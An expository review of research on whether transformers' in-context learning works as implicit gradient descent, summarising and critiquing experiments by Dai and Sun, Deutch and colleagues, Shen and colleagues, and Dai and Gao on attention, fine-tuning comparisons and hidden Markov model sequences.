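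Shen and colleagues also compare weights. If the construction were the size of LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices would be zero. LLaMa-7B's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is only weak evidence that the model doesn't implement the construction, because rotating all the construction's token vectors gives a network that computes the same function with almost no zeros.

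### Reading examples as fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. They drop the softmax and split the attention sum into two parts, one for the query text's own tokens and one for the examples. For a query vector q, the output is

W₀q + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

where W₀ comes from the query text, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values of the example tokens. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of this form to its weights, with inputs in place of the keys and scaled error signals in place of the values. Dai, Sun and colleagues therefore call the values "meta-gradients" and treat the examples' contribution as an update to W₀.

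The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it holds for any keys and values, including those of a network with random weights. Blaine asks which function the meta-gradient is a gradient of, since the paper doesn't name one. The loss −Σᵢ vᵢ·(Wkᵢ) always has the right gradient with respect to W, but it is linear in W, so in general it has no minimum, and it doesn't compare predictions with labels. In the one-layer regression construction, by contrast, the values contain the labels and the step reduces the squared error.

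The experiments used two pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. Each model either read up to 32 examples in its prompt or trained on the same examples and then answered without them. Fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in prompt order. Dai, Sun and colleagues list several similarities between the two methods, including that both use the same examples in the same order and directly affect only keys and values. Blaine objects that these similarities follow from the design of the comparison.

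In-context learning and fine-tuning agreed on many predictions, but two unrelated methods could overlap this much, because in-context learning was more accurate overall. Of the queries that the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning, it also got 86% (smaller model) or 89% (larger model) right with examples in the prompt. For the smaller model, average accuracy was about 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with examples in the prompt. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, in-context learning got 92.7% of all queries right and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected.

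Inside the network, the similarity was much lower. The two methods' changes to the attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes. Blaine notes that random changes usually make a model worse, while both methods improve it. Changes that improve a model may resemble each other whatever their cause.

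Dai, Sun and colleagues also designed a form of attention modelled on momentum, which adds a weighted sum of earlier value vectors to the output. In models with 350 million parameters, it raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They take this as support for their account, but they also say the change strengthens attention's bias towards recent tokens, which other work had found helpful for language modelling. The gain may therefore have nothing to do with gradient descent.

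Blaine accepts the one-layer result of von Oswald and colleagues but doubts it extends to ordinary transformers, because the match was imperfect with softmax attention or MLPs. Blaine also suspected that GD++ matched deeper networks only because it had extra parameters to tune. Lutz and colleagues have since answered that objection for linear attention by reading GD++ from trained weights. The comments on Blaine's post contain no identifiable reply from either team.

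### Untrained models get similar scores

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the experiments on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the score for attention outputs. Dai, Sun and colleagues had scaled each output vector to length one before computing the changes. Suppose the output without examples is z, and two methods add unrelated random vectors r and r′, each √3 times as long as z. Without scaling, the changes have a cosine similarity of about zero. With scaling, they are proportional to r − z and r′ − z, and because both contain −z, their similarity is 1/4, higher than either published average. Removing the scaling lowered the model's average score from 0.187 to 0.102.

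Deutch and colleagues also corrected the score for attention maps, the weights that tokens receive before the softmax. The original score compared the maps themselves, which are similar partly because both start from the same model. The new score compares only how the maps changed from that starting point.

They then computed both scores for untrained models, which don't learn from examples in the prompt. The table gives averages over the five datasets that have results for every row. The last row is a modified form of fine-tuning, described below.

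| Model and type of fine-tuning | Attention outputs | Attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, ordinary | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and layer normalization trained, ordinary | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained, ordinary | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Trained, layer-causal | 0.17 | 0.32 |

For attention outputs, the untrained models did at least as well as the trained one. For attention maps, the trained model scored higher on average and on three of the five datasets, so Deutch and colleagues claim too much when they say that untrained models score at least as well. They also overstate the result when they call it strong evidence against the fine-tuning account. It mainly removes evidence for that account, because a score that an untrained model can match isn't evidence that training produced an optimizer.

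Their other objection is that a layer in a forward pass has access only to what earlier layers have computed, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning its update depends on gradients from all the later layers. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried layer-causal gradient descent, which converts each layer's output directly into a next-token prediction, computes the loss there and updates only that layer. This raised both scores, though they remained low. Deutch and colleagues acknowledge that the method's larger updates may partly explain the increase. The objection doesn't affect the regression constructions, where a layer can compute the gradient of a linear model from information it already has.

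### Example order and output distributions

Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in LLaMa-7B on four classification datasets, using one to eight examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, for 200 passes over the examples. The single-layer versions were meant to represent a small model hidden inside the large one, but they are a rough substitute because in the regression construction the stored labels change while the value matrix stays fixed.

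In Shen and colleagues' main comparison, on the news dataset AGNews with four examples, the ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy on AGNews and 49% on SST-2 with eight examples, and 69% and 75% with 512. Shen and colleagues describe the results with 512 examples as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer. They suggest that in in-context learning, the model uses the examples to recognise the task and then relies on what it learned in pretraining.

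They also tested whether order matters by putting eight AGNews examples in ten random orders. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples, so order can't affect it, but reordering the examples considerably changed the output probabilities of in-context learning. They conclude that in-context learning and gradient descent are unlikely to be equivalent. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent does depend on order if it processes examples one at a time, as in the experiments by Dai, Sun and colleagues.

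In-context learning was still more sensitive to order than fine-tuning when Shen and colleagues used small batches, including single examples. They found the same on two other models, Qwen-7B and GPT-J. But they measured the fine-tuned models only every 20 passes, and sensitivity to order fell as training continued, so they didn't compare the two after a single pass, when order should matter most. The results rule out full-batch gradient descent on the language model's own weights, but not an online method that a causal mask would make sensitive to order.

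### Sequences from hidden Markov models

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to regression, in which the language model predicts the next symbol from a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The prompt is one long string of these symbols, and nearly all the information about the process has to come from it.

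They tested 12 pretrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 such processes, without fine-tuning. As the context grew towards 4,096 symbols, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities, though some models got worse on the longest prompts.

The researchers then compared the language models with several classical methods, including n-gram methods, which predict from the last n symbols, and spectral methods, which use the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples. None matched the language models in every setting. The researchers ruled out Baum–Welch, a standard method that repeatedly re-estimates the process's probabilities, because it was already accurate on short prompts, where the language models weren't.

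As part of this comparison, the researchers fitted a linear n-gram model in three ways. With squared error, online gradient descent performed worse than the language models, while the exact ridge regression solution matched them. But online gradient descent also matched them with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting symbols. Either a first-order or a second-order method can therefore account for the language models' performance, depending on the loss.

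The paper's main result about gradient descent, Theorem 3.2, proves by construction that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to log n can run about log n steps of gradient descent on an n-gram model with cross-entropy loss. The proof also shows why the network wouldn't need gradient descent. The network first counts how often each symbol followed earlier occurrences of the last n symbols. If A followed seven times and B three times, gradient descent gradually moves the predicted probability of A towards 0.7, but an attention head that averages over the same ten positions gives 0.7 immediately.

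Dai, Gao and colleagues trained linear probes on the pretrained model Qwen-3-1.7B and then edited its activations. Each edit replaced the value that a probe read for one sequence with the value for another. When the model had to combine information from many noisy symbols, edits based on a four-symbol n-gram method steered its output better than edits based on single-symbol or spectral methods. All three worked in an easier setting, where the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state.

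Dai, Gao and colleagues conclude that language models learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations". The edits give some support to the finite window, but not to gradient descent, because the n-gram weights behind the probes came from ridge regression. The main interventions also edited the n-gram method's prediction of the next symbol and not its weights, although the probes could recover both. In the harder setting, edits worked only in late layers, which already represent the output, so changing a prediction there reveals little about how the model arrived at it.

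This task could support a better test because S is known again. If a method predicts from the latest symbol alone, S is diagonal and its diagonal entries are the symbol counts. Suppose A appears 900 times and B 100 times, and a fixed symbol always follows each. With squared error and a step size of 1/900, gradient descent learns what follows A in one step, but after ten steps it still lacks 31% of the weights for B. Newton's method learns both at once. If a language model's intermediate layers learned the rule for B much more slowly, that would favor a first-order method. Equal speed would be consistent with Newton's method, but also with an attention head that looks up earlier occurrences of B.
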